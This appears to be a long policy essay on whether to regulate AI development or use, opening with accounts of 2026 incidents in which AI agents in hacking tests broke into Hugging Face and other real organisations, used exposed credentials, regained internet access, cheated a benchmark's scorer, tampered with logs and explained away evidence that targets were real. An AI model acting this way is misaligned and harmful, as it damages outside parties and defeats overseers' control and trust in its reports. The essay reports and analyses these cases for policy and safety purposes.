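Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI began to investigate on 19 July, after an alert about suspicious activity in its network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the activity to the intrusion.

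OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June another alert led staff to a test in which agents were probing the company's network, but the people on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the following day agents had regained access to the internet.

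OpenAI let two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour at its offices for a total of six days. They found that the agents had developed a cheat for the whole of ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. Six days is a short time to investigate such a large incident, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the report.

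Outsiders were affected during training as well as testing. On 13 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run needed a file that it could not find. It took a Hugging Face user's credential, which somebody had left exposed online, and used it to search for the file. OpenAI reports no damage from this.

### Anthropic's three intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models were also taking hacking tests with their usual safeguards against misuse switched off. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but its testing partner's machines were connected to the internet without either company knowing.

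| Model | Outside party | Damage | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company that shared its name with the fictional target | The model took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data | It continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Users of a public software registry, including a security company | Malicious software that the model published ran on 15 systems, and the model used the security company's credentials to go further | It persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
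| Internal research model | A company that the model found after scanning about 9,000 targets | The model broke into an application | It stopped |

The earliest intrusions happened in April, but Anthropic did not find them until 24 July. It contacted the organisations three days later, and the two it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

### Development or use?

On one reading, these cases refute the premise that harm occurs only in use. OpenAI was testing what its research model could do, which is part of development. Nobody asked the model to attack Hugging Face, but it did, and harmed a business that had no role in the test. Because the model had no customers, nobody could have been punished under a law that applied only to customers.

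Supporters of use-only regulation can answer that OpenAI was the user. It started the agents, gave them a task and paid for their computing power. A manufacturer that crashes a prototype aircraft into a house is using the aircraft, even though no airline has bought it. Similarly, the harm occurred when OpenAI ran the model, and nothing suggests that the pre-training calculations hurt anyone.

This is a fair description of what happened, but it means the slogan "regulate use, not development" rules out much less regulation. If running an agent in a test is a use, so is running one during reinforcement learning, when it practises with real tools. A legislature could then require secure sandboxes, monitoring and incident reports at AI laboratories and call these rules regulation of use. Jeremy Howard's proposal already works this way, because it counts a model as deployed once its developer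 connects it to outside systems. Perault wants regulators to stay far away from model development, so he would have to say which of these rules he accepts.

Another reply, supported by good evidence, is that badly arranged tests caused the harm. In later tests, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also had a system that monitors agents' written reasoning, but had not applied it to the original tests. The company estimates that the current version of this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic, in its first report, likewise described its intrusions as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends).

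A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a less reassuring explanation, citing weak operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour. The models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The paper also discusses a case in which the UK's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, so an accidental connection cannot explain that case.

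Anthropic also tested whether training can produce such behaviour by training a model on 80 flawed sets of tasks on which it could score well by cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside companies. The same model before the flawed training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved much less badly. The targets were simulated, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its ordinary training is sound. But the experiment suggests that a developer's training choices affect how likely an agent is to attack someone, so better sandboxes alone would not solve the whole problem.

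The incidents also complicate the case for development-based rules, because most of the damage came from safety tests. Developers use these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, but a law that required more tests could lead to more escapes. Hacking tests are particularly risky because they reward persistence and developers run them many thousands of times. A legislature that requires dangerous tests therefore also needs to require containment, as the rules on recombinant DNA did.

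### Was Casado's condition met?

Taken literally, the condition was not met, because OpenAI did stop the agents. Its own analysis suggests that ordinary precautions would have stopped them sooner.

It is less clear whether the risk was new, since experimental software has spread beyond its developers' control before. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and accidentally disabled thousands of them. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But Morris's program followed the steps he had written, while OpenAI's agents discovered flaws that nobody knew about, divided the work among themselves and chose a target that no human had named. That combination is hard to find in earlier computer systems.

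The condition is also a poor test of when to regulate. If nobody could contain a system, a rule requiring containment would achieve nothing, and only a ban would help. Containment rules are worth having when a careful developer can contain a system but a careless one may not, which describes OpenAI's agents well.

Use-only advocates had an early opportunity to respond on 27 July, six days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, when a16z posted a podcast by Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026, *Steven Sinofsky*). Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, argued that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it and that existing laws may already address many of the risks. The incident does not appear in a16z's summary of the conversation.

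### Testing existing law in court

Sinofsky's claim about existing laws is now before the courts. In September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke a California law against knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone to access it, without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

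LASST also cites a California statute, in force since January 2026, that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST still has to prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST accuses the company of knowing that hundreds of its agents were out of control. The warnings in May and June partly support this, but OpenAI can reply that the staff who saw them did not foresee an attack on another company.

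The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act raises a similar difficulty. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a company could be liable for recklessness under the Act if it deliberately disabled an AI's safeguards while leaving it connected to an outside network, but the recklessness provision still requires the access to be intentional. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's. A court would therefore have to decide whether an agent's intention counts as the company's.

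Negligence is a more natural claim, because it requires only carelessness that a reasonable company would have avoided. OpenAI practically supplied the evidence when it reported that it had left a working monitor off. However, American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, and Hugging Face may have suffered little else. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. LASST, a nonprofit, is suing partly under California's unfair competition law. That law generally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves, so LASST may have to show what it lost.

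Anthropic's cases show a more basic weakness in relying on lawsuits. The companies that had noticed nothing could not have sued until Anthropic told them. Liability therefore depended on disclosure by the company that might have to pay, which gives a developer a reason not to look for harm. Anthropic deserves credit for looking, but a less scrupulous developer might not look. At an August event co-hosted by LawAI (2026), its US policy director, Mackenzie Arnold, argued that voluntary reports had not been enough. She called for mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate serious incidents, and more information about how companies use their models internally.

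Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also sued OpenAI. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) describes his claim that, by 25 September, known hacks by OpenAI's agents had risen to several dozen, including attempts on the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. He has yet to prove these allegations. In response to LASST's suit, OpenAI says that it has published information about the incidents, slowed development and held back a model that fell short of its safety standards.

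Uthmeier wants the court to forbid OpenAI to develop new models without safety measures approved by a third party. If he succeeds, a judge enforcing existing law will have imposed something close to a licensing requirement on development, so relying on existing law does not necessarily leave development unregulated. The requirement would apply to OpenAI but not to its rivals, and it would lack the published standards and deadlines that a good licensing statute provides.

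### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights before release harms only the developer until someone runs the model. This is consistent with the premise that harm occurs only in use, but that premise does not imply that the law should wait until then, because the thief can remove the model's safeguards and may work for a foreign state that American prosecutors cannot reach.

A model's large file size gives the developer some protection against theft. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, or 8 trillion bits in total. A thief could copy it in about two and a quarter hours over a connection that carries a billion bits a second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a million bits a second, the same theft would take about 93 days, and security staff would have far longer to notice it.

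Anthropic's security team took a related precaution in 2026 by setting computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights. The company had concluded in April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work.

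People can also use a restricted model without stealing it. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) describes how outsiders reached that model through a chain of breaches at companies supplying other software. A developer can cut off this kind of access, unlike the use of stolen weights, but the case shows that withholding a model from release does not by itself keep outsiders from using it.

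### Internal deployment

Companies often give internal agents access that no customer would receive, including to the software used to train the next model. A flaw that an agent introduces there could reach customers months later in a different product.

The July incident shows how far such access can spread. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. In one of that day's test runs, agents using a different unreleased model found keys and forging tools left by earlier agents and used them to regain access that OpenAI had not granted. OpenAI reports no theft of weights by the agents. But Anthropic now lists its own models hacking out of its systems among the risks it must guard against.

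Developers have good reasons to limit internal access even without a law, since they would be the first victims. Anthropic now monitors most internal use of frontier agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its Astra models whenever they use tools. But both companies made many of these changes after an incident or in a hurry, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the changes work. Some current laws cover internal use, though legislators disagree about how much.

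### Controlling only release, as with medicines

An opinion article in the Observer proposes a compromise in which companies could keep developing more capable models, but each model would have to pass tests of safety, security and reliability before wide release. Government regulators could carry out the tests, or developers could agree on common standards and hire independent evaluators. The article compares this with medicine, where laboratories constantly create potentially dangerous compounds, but safety testing keeps unsafe ones out of pharmacies.

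This proposal has advantages. Release exposes far more people to a model than testing does, and a regulator can identify a release more easily than a dangerous experiment. Academic research would remain largely unregulated. A check before release is especially valuable for open-weight models because nobody can recall them afterward.

A rule on release alone would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. Such a rule could even increase the risks from internal use. If a company needed approval to sell a model but not to use it, it might keep its most capable models in-house for longer and run them with fewer checks.

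Medicine is also a poor precedent for leaving development unregulated. In the United States, a company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration before it first gives a new drug to people. The application includes results from laboratory and animal tests and a plan for the trial, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial from starting. An ethics board must approve the plan too. If a participant dies from an unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, the company has seven days to tell the agency.

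Congress tightened control of drug trials after thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug, caused harm during testing in the United States. The regulator had not approved the drug for sale, but that did not stop the company seeking approval from giving it to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called clinical investigation. About 20,000 patients took it, and some of the women had babies with severe birth defects.

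The full medical model, applied to AI, would leave ordinary laboratory work fairly free and regulate experiments at the point where they could hurt someone. A developer might have to notify a regulator before testing a model's hacking ability with working tools, name a person with authority to stop the test, and report any escape within days. The report would have to cover escapes that hurt nobody, because OpenAI's most useful warnings came before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. AI developers would have a harder duty than drug companies in one respect, because volunteers in a drug trial know they are taking part and can refuse, while Hugging Face had no chance to consent to OpenAI's test.

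## What it costs to enforce rules on development and rules on use

A rule requiring developers to contain dangerous tests works only if officials can find those developers and check on them. Perault's last premise is that the burdens of rules on development outweigh their benefits, and the difficulty of enforcing them is one of those burdens. But rules on use also need enforcement, and they usually apply to many more businesses.

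### Koonin's three constraints

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, gives three reasons for doubting that governments can control the development of frontier models worldwide.

The first problem is verification. Inspectors can look for nuclear weapons programmes because these need large plants and rare materials. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but a laboratory that orders dangerous DNA or runs large trials may leave traces. Koonin thinks AI development leaves none, because companies use similar data centres for advertising and weather forecasting, researchers have published the main training methods, and anyone with the weights can copy them in seconds. He writes that nobody could tell a 70-billion-parameter training run on rented computers from a weather forecast, and that "a credit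 card and a cloud account will suffice".

Koonin also expects governments to break any agreement that hurts them. Many signed climate agreements but missed their targets once they saw the costs. With AI they would have a stronger motive to cheat, because better models bring military advantages. Democracies would comply while authoritarian states kept their programmes secret, so a treaty would mainly restrain the countries he worries about least.

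His last reason is that AI is too useful. Most countries gave up little when they renounced nuclear weapons, but slower AI development could mean worse cancer diagnosis and lower crop yields. Oncologists and farmers would press their governments to abandon the restrictions.

These are good reasons to doubt that a treaty could stop or slow AI everywhere. They are weaker as objections to domestic rules, as Koonin recognises. He wants frontier developers in the United States to record their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to show the records confidentially to a government body, which could require changes before a problem became a crisis. These requirements would be rules on development, although Koonin opposes making companies wait for official approval before release. He also warns that record-keeping can turn into "compliance theater".

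A developer that disliked supervision could move abroad, as Koonin points out. But it would probably still want American customers, and Congress can regulate the sale of models in the United States as well as their training. The argument about benefits applies to rules that delay better models, and many of the rules under discussion would hardly delay them. An oncologist, for example, loses little when a developer has to protect its weights from theft.

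### How to count training compute

Whether a training run is easy to hide depends on its size. Engineers estimate the training compute of an ordinary language model with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token of training text, the computer does about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations per weight.

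The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and less than half of California's 10^26, so a model can exceed one threshold without exceeding the other.

The unit is a total number of operations, like the distance a car has driven. People often confuse it with operations per second, which is like the car's speed. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this mistake when they describe the threshold in SB 1047. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded, used both measures. It set one threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model and another of 10^20 operations per second for the computing capacity of a data centre (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). A data centre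 running at that speed would need about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations.

Koonin doesn't say how much text his 70-billion-parameter model would be trained on. If it were 15 trillion tokens, training would take about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold for extra duties and about one-sixteenth of California's.

Suppose one chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Koonin's run and a run at California's threshold would then compare as follows.

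| | Koonin's example | A run at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 4.4 million | 69 million |
| Rental cost | About $9 million | About $139 million |
| Chips needed to finish in 100 days | About 1,800 | About 29,000 |

Few people could charge a $9 million rental to a credit card, and the cloud company would know who was renting 1,800 chips for 100 days, even if it did not know why. Koonin may still be right that an outside observer would notice nothing. But American frontier rules are aimed at larger runs. A run of 10^26 operations takes a large building full of scarce chips, which a company could hardly hide from its own government. A foreign government might still hide one from inspectors among its other data centres, so the calculation supports domestic supervision more than it supports a treaty.

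### How many developers, and for how long

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in July 2025 that five to ten American firms produced frontier systems. An agency could get to know ten firms well. Koonin refers to dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions, a count that presumably includes many organisations training models well behind the leaders.

Those organisations may not be far behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index of capability. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model.

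Public benchmarks may overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. A four-month lag would then be closer to seven or eight months. Part of the difference may arise because outside companies ran the open models for the private tests, and some of these companies run them badly. Even eight months is a short time to repair every hospital's computers.

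Falling training costs could also make a development rule much more expensive to enforce. Suppose training a model with some dangerous capability costs $400 million today. If the price fell tenfold each year, it would be $400,000 after three years. If it fell threefold each year, it would be about $15 million. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and the price of answering a question with a finished model can fall much faster than the price of training one.

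To keep that capability under control, a government would have to supervise more developers each year. It might begin with ten companies and specialised chips, then add universities and ordinary computers. No sharp line separates AI from other software, so an agency with a broad mandate could end up regulating much of computing. Other countries would have to do the same, but no international body has the power to make them.

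The alternative is to regulate only the most capable models at any given time. The number of supervised companies could then stay small, because the rule would stop covering older models as new ones appeared. This approach is suited to giving early warning of new capabilities, but less suited to controlling a capability that stays dangerous however old the model is, such as skill in designing a biological weapon.

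Even a rule that covers only the leading developers could come to cover others, who would catch up if it held the leaders back for long. A cap on capability would slow the leaders a great deal, so it would need a much larger inspectorate than a duty to report test results, which would barely slow them.

### Why compute is becoming a worse guide

A regulator that wants to cover only the leaders needs a way to identify them. Legislators chose training compute because, for several years, models trained with more of it were generally more capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations as a rough attempt to cover the generation after GPT-4, and they know of no research showing that models become especially dangerous at that level.

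In September 2024, shortly before the governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason through a question before answering. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A paper from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, although Ball and Ramakrishnan caution that the figure could be wrong. If OpenAI had trained a model of that size on as much text as Llama 3.1, the formula would give about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, below both the European and the Californian thresholds.

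Reasoning also moves some of the computation from training to use. A finished model needs only the first two operations per weight to produce a token, so a model with 100 billion weights performs about 10^14 operations to write an answer of 500 tokens. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it performs about 10^16. The longer reasoning may let it solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute stays the same.

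Synthetic data, which one model writes to train another, makes the total itself uncertain. Take a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens, so that the formula gives 6 × 10^24. Suppose that an older model with a trillion weights wrote 2.5 trillion of those tokens. Writing them took:

2 × 10^12 × (2.5 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^24 FLOP

If the law counts this work, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer crosses the European threshold. Otherwise, the developer stays well below it.

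Legislators would also have to decide what to do about other kinds of computation. Engineers often restart a run from a saved copy after a crash, and the lost work could be counted or left out. The same is true of any learning that continues after a model's release. A large model might also be used to find a more efficient design for a small one, which would then owe much of its ability to computation not included in its own total. If states answered these questions differently, a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another even if both used the same numerical threshold. Companies could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold, and officials would have to audit the runs to catch them.

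Reinforcement learning makes the threshold even less reliable. When lawmakers first adopted compute thresholds, pre-training accounted for about 99% of training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated post-training's share at 10% to 20%, and many expected it to rise. Post-training can make a model much more capable with relatively little compute, so two models with the same total training compute may differ greatly in what they can do.

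Caputo feared that these changes would also make the industry harder to monitor. If companies no longer needed enormous pre-training runs, many more of them might reach the frontier by different methods, and regulators could not rely on knowing a few leading companies. He suggested monitoring other inputs too, including data, new algorithms and the computing power that companies use to run their models.

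If a law applied only after a company found that its model behaved dangerously, for example by deceiving people, the company would not have to calculate training compute, but it would have a reason not to look for such behaviour. Developers can also estimate training compute before a run begins, when there is no model to test, so compute is useful for duties that start early, such as securing the weights of a partly trained model.

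After vetoing SB 1047, the governor of California asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds imperfect but often necessary. They recommend that lawmakers allow for changes to both what a threshold measures and where it is set, and they mention a model's number of users as another possible measure. Counting users would better indicate how many people a faulty model could affect, but it would miss a model that a company used only internally.

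### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would choose companies by their spending first and look at their models afterwards. A developer would meet the threshold if it spent at least $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to spend that much this year. The figure is illustrative, and lawmakers could choose another or count only spending on computing.

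They compare this with the difference between banks and drugs. A medicine does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after selling it. A bank's products can suddenly become risky if the bank manages its other business badly, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. On this view, frontier developers are more like banks because they keep changing their models and one failure can spread. For example, a model with a hidden fault may help train its successor or monitor the company's security.

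An entity-based law also avoids having to define a "new model". Developers alter their models all the time, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to define how large a change makes a model new. An entity-based law could instead require a company to report at fixed intervals on any dangerous capabilities it has found in any model it is training, storing or running, and to report major decisions in between. The law could also cover risks outside the models, such as a careless hiring process that lets a saboteur in.

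A $1 billion threshold would exempt most start-ups. Even the unusual founders Appenzeller described, who raise $100 million soon after their doctorates, would be far below it. Agencies could then concentrate their few experts on the companies at the frontier.

The trigger has weak points, some of which Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss. A developer might avoid it by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators in other fields already handle this by treating companies under common control as one, and the tactic would be easy to spot among so few firms.

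A more serious problem is that a developer that spends less could build a dangerous model without being covered. At the rental price assumed earlier, the computing for seven runs of 10^26 FLOP each would cost less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no good answer if highly dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers. They doubt that strict limits on possessing models would work, and they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

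Conversely, a company could spend $2 billion on mediocre models and face the same duties as the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording also depends on whether a project foreseeably aims at abilities "comparable to or surpassing" typical human cognition, which a company's lawyers could dispute for years. And a fixed spending threshold will cover more companies as spending rises. They reply that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do, and that legislators without technical training can follow it more easily.

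A law could also regulate the whole company, but only once it trains a model that reaches a compute threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP. This would cover developers that reach the threshold on a smaller budget, but it would bring back the difficulties of counting compute.

### Texas HB 1709 and the job advertisement

Use-based rules don't require regulators to identify frontier developers, but they do require them to identify the uses that matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this can cost more. Their main example is Texas HB 1709, a bill that Republican state representative Giovanni Capriglione filed in December 2024. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes another writer who similarly argues that regulating by use often produces a far broader scope.

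They imagine a business that advertises a job on social media. The platform uses an algorithm to select who sees the advertisement, and the bill covered AI systems involved in decisions about jobs, so the business might have had to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan before posting. They think an employer who used a language model to draft the job description could have faced the same requirements.

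The bill Capriglione filed, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, makes the outcome less certain. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a small business, but the bill exempted any company that counts as small under federal rules. So suppose instead that a large hospital chain in Houston advertises for nurses.

The bill covered "any decision" with a material effect on a consumer's access to an employment opportunity. Choosing who sees the advertisement might count, because a nurse who never sees it is unlikely to apply. However, the AI system also had to be a "substantial factor" in the decision, meaning that it was likely to change the outcome and weighed more heavily than any other factor. The platform's algorithm probably meets this test when it selects who sees the advertisement, but it does not meet it for hiring decisions, which the chain's managers make after interviews.

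A court would also have had to decide who was deploying the algorithm. The bill defined deploying as putting a system into effect or commercialising it, which describes the platform better than the hospital chain. Its definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting in an "employment context". Read literally, that might have excluded people looking for jobs, although the bill was plainly meant to protect them.

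The hospital chain would therefore have had a good defence. Its lawyers might still have advised it to write the assessment, because Texas could fine a company between $50,000 and $100,000 for each ordinary violation it did not correct. The attorney general had to give 30 days' notice first, so a company could instead have waited for a warning and then written the assessment. Either way, companies would have had to pay for assessments nobody needed or for legal advice because the wording was vague.

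An earlier, broader draft, also called the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, applied if AI was merely a "contributing factor" in a decision, which would have made the job advertisement much harder to exclude. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, regretted the narrowing. He told Meyer (2025), in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, that employers could escape the narrower version by having a person rubber-stamp the program's recommendations, and that this had already happened under New York City's law on AI in hiring.

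Ball and Scherer objected to the same bill for opposite reasons, and both had a point. A broad definition makes companies write assessments for harmless uses, but narrowing it lets them avoid assessments for harmful ones.

### What an assessment would have involved

An employer using a system that was clearly covered, such as a program that ranks job applicants, had to assess it every year. The assessment described the system's purpose, data, performance, security and monitoring, and any foreseeable risk of discrimination. The employer also had to tell applicants about the system and explain a decision if an applicant appealed.

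The bill required a new assessment within 90 days of a substantial modification. Ball predicted that businesses using frontier language models would constantly be rewriting their documents, because developers modify those models almost monthly. But the bill counted a deliberate change as substantial only if it increased the risk of discrimination. It also let a company cover several similar systems in one assessment and reuse an assessment written for another law. These provisions would have reduced the work, though an employer would still have had to find out whether each update increased the risk.

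Ball and Ramakrishnan add that employers would have faced technical questions that expert researchers struggle to answer. However, the bill required employers to provide only information they could reasonably know, and it required developers to give employers the documents they needed. This would have shifted some of the cost back to developers. HB 1709 also required developers to keep detailed records of the data behind their generative models and to withdraw systems that broke the rules. The bill thus placed many duties on development even though it regulated by use.

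One provision went further and prohibited any AI system "capable of producing" certain unlawful sexual images, whatever its developer intended. Meyer reports that critics warned the bill might outlaw general-purpose models such as GPT-4o. Scherer, who supported much of the bill, thought this provision raised free-speech concerns.

Ball and Ramakrishnan predict that the bill would discourage people from trying new uses, as well as create paperwork. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that economies gain most from a general-purpose technology when many people find their own uses for it. If each use could lead to a fine, senior managers would want to sign off on each one, and a nurse with a good idea for arranging shifts might never get to try it. This effect is plausible, but the bill would have covered important decisions about people, not every office task.

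Texas never found out what HB 1709 would cost to enforce. According to BillTrack50, the bill got no further than a committee referral on 14 March 2025. Legislators proposed a replacement, HB 149, the same day, and it became law in June (AGORA, *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)*). The new act depends much more on intent than HB 1709 did. One section forbids developing or deploying a system with the sole intent of violating people's constitutional rights.

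### Start-ups and open-weight developers

Whether a rule hurts start-ups depends more on its exemptions than on whether it regulates use or development. The table compares four kinds of rule.

| Rule | Who pays first | Start-ups | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold of 10^26 FLOP | Developers of the largest models | Exempt unless they can afford a very large run | Covered on the same terms as others |
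| Spending trigger of $1 billion | The biggest developers | Almost all exempt | Exempt unless they spend that much |
| HB 1709 as filed | Larger businesses that build, sell or use AI for important decisions | Exempt while small under federal rules | Exempt on certain conditions |
| Existing law, applied after harm | Police, agencies and victims, then whoever loses in court | Exposed to lawsuits | Exposed to lawsuits |

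Perault predicts that rules on development will burden small companies most. The worry is reasonable for a rule with no threshold, since a fixed cost of $500,000 could bankrupt a company with seven employees but would hardly matter to Google. It is much less convincing for a rule that applies only to training runs costing more than $100 million, because a company that can pay for such a run can usually pay for lawyers.

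Most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models, so a badly drafted rule on use may affect them more than a rule on development would. Exempting start-ups would not remove every cost. If a seven-person company sold a large bank a program for ranking job applicants, the bank would need information from the company for its own assessment and would probably demand it in the contract. A start-up could also lose sales if its customers decided that using AI was not worth the paperwork. But a start-up that depends on someone else's model benefits if the developer has already tested it.

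A law that required developers to guarantee that their models are harmless would end open release, as *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* warns. A duty to test a model and publish the results would not, although open-weight developers would have to do more of the work before release because they can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.

A rule that binds only users should suit open-weight developers better, since they need not track what happens to each copy. But the details of a bill can remove this advantage, as in HB 1709. Its open-source exemption required developers to take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody could use the system for a high-risk purpose without substantially modifying it. That condition is hard to meet for a general-purpose model, which can rank job applicants without any modification. The bill also required open-source developers to release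 enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a similar system, and many developers who publish weights do not release that much. The exemption might therefore not have covered most of the popular open-weight models.

### Predicted and measured costs

Most claims about these costs are predictions by people with a stake in the outcome. Perault's firm invests in AI start-ups. Hodan Omaar, who told Meyer that HB 1709 would add a third layer of regulation to existing laws against discrimination, works for a think tank that receives money from Alphabet and Microsoft. They may still be right, but none of them offers a measured cost. Epoch AI has measured how far open-weight models lag, but its estimates concern how long a rule might remain useful, not its cost.

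The number of regulated businesses can determine which kind of rule costs more, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten developers each spend $10 million a year complying with a rule on frontier models, for a total of $100 million. If a rule on use requires 5,000 companies to assess four AI systems each per year, at $10,000 per assessment, it costs $200 million. If it covers only 1,000 companies, it costs $40 million and is cheaper than the rule on development.

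The two rules also address different harms. HB 1709 was mainly about discrimination against applicants, borrowers and tenants, which testing a model's hacking ability would not prevent. Nor would an employer's assessment have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face. A legislature that wants to prevent both kinds of harm therefore can't save money by choosing only the cheaper rule.

Better figures could come from laws already in force. Researchers could ask the companies that SB 53 covers how many hours they spend on their safety frameworks and whether they delayed any release as a result. They could also ask employers in New York City how much they spend complying with the hiring law and whether they avoid it by adding a human signature. A low cost would be poor evidence in favor of the hiring law if most employers were avoiding it.

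## What current laws attach to

Most legislatures that have acted on frontier models have not accepted the argument for regulating use alone. The European Union regulates both uses and models. In the United States, three states have passed laws on frontier developers, and Colorado has passed one on uses. Congress has not passed a comprehensive law of either kind. The table shows the status of the main rules in December 2026.

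| Rules | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI | Use, such as hiring or lending | Risk management, human oversight, checks before sale | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models | Model, with more duties above 10^25 FLOP | Documentation and, for the largest models, testing, security and incident reports | Began in August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
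| California SB 53 | Model above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Model and company, much as in California | Similar to California's, with a new oversight office | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Model and company, much as in California | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties a year later |
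| Colorado's 2026 law | Use in important decisions about people | Mainly notices | Signed in May 2026 |

### How the EU added models to a law about uses

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that regulated AI almost entirely by use. It would have banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placed strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Most other AI would have faced few new rules or none. A system's category depended mainly on its intended purpose, as described by the company supplying it.

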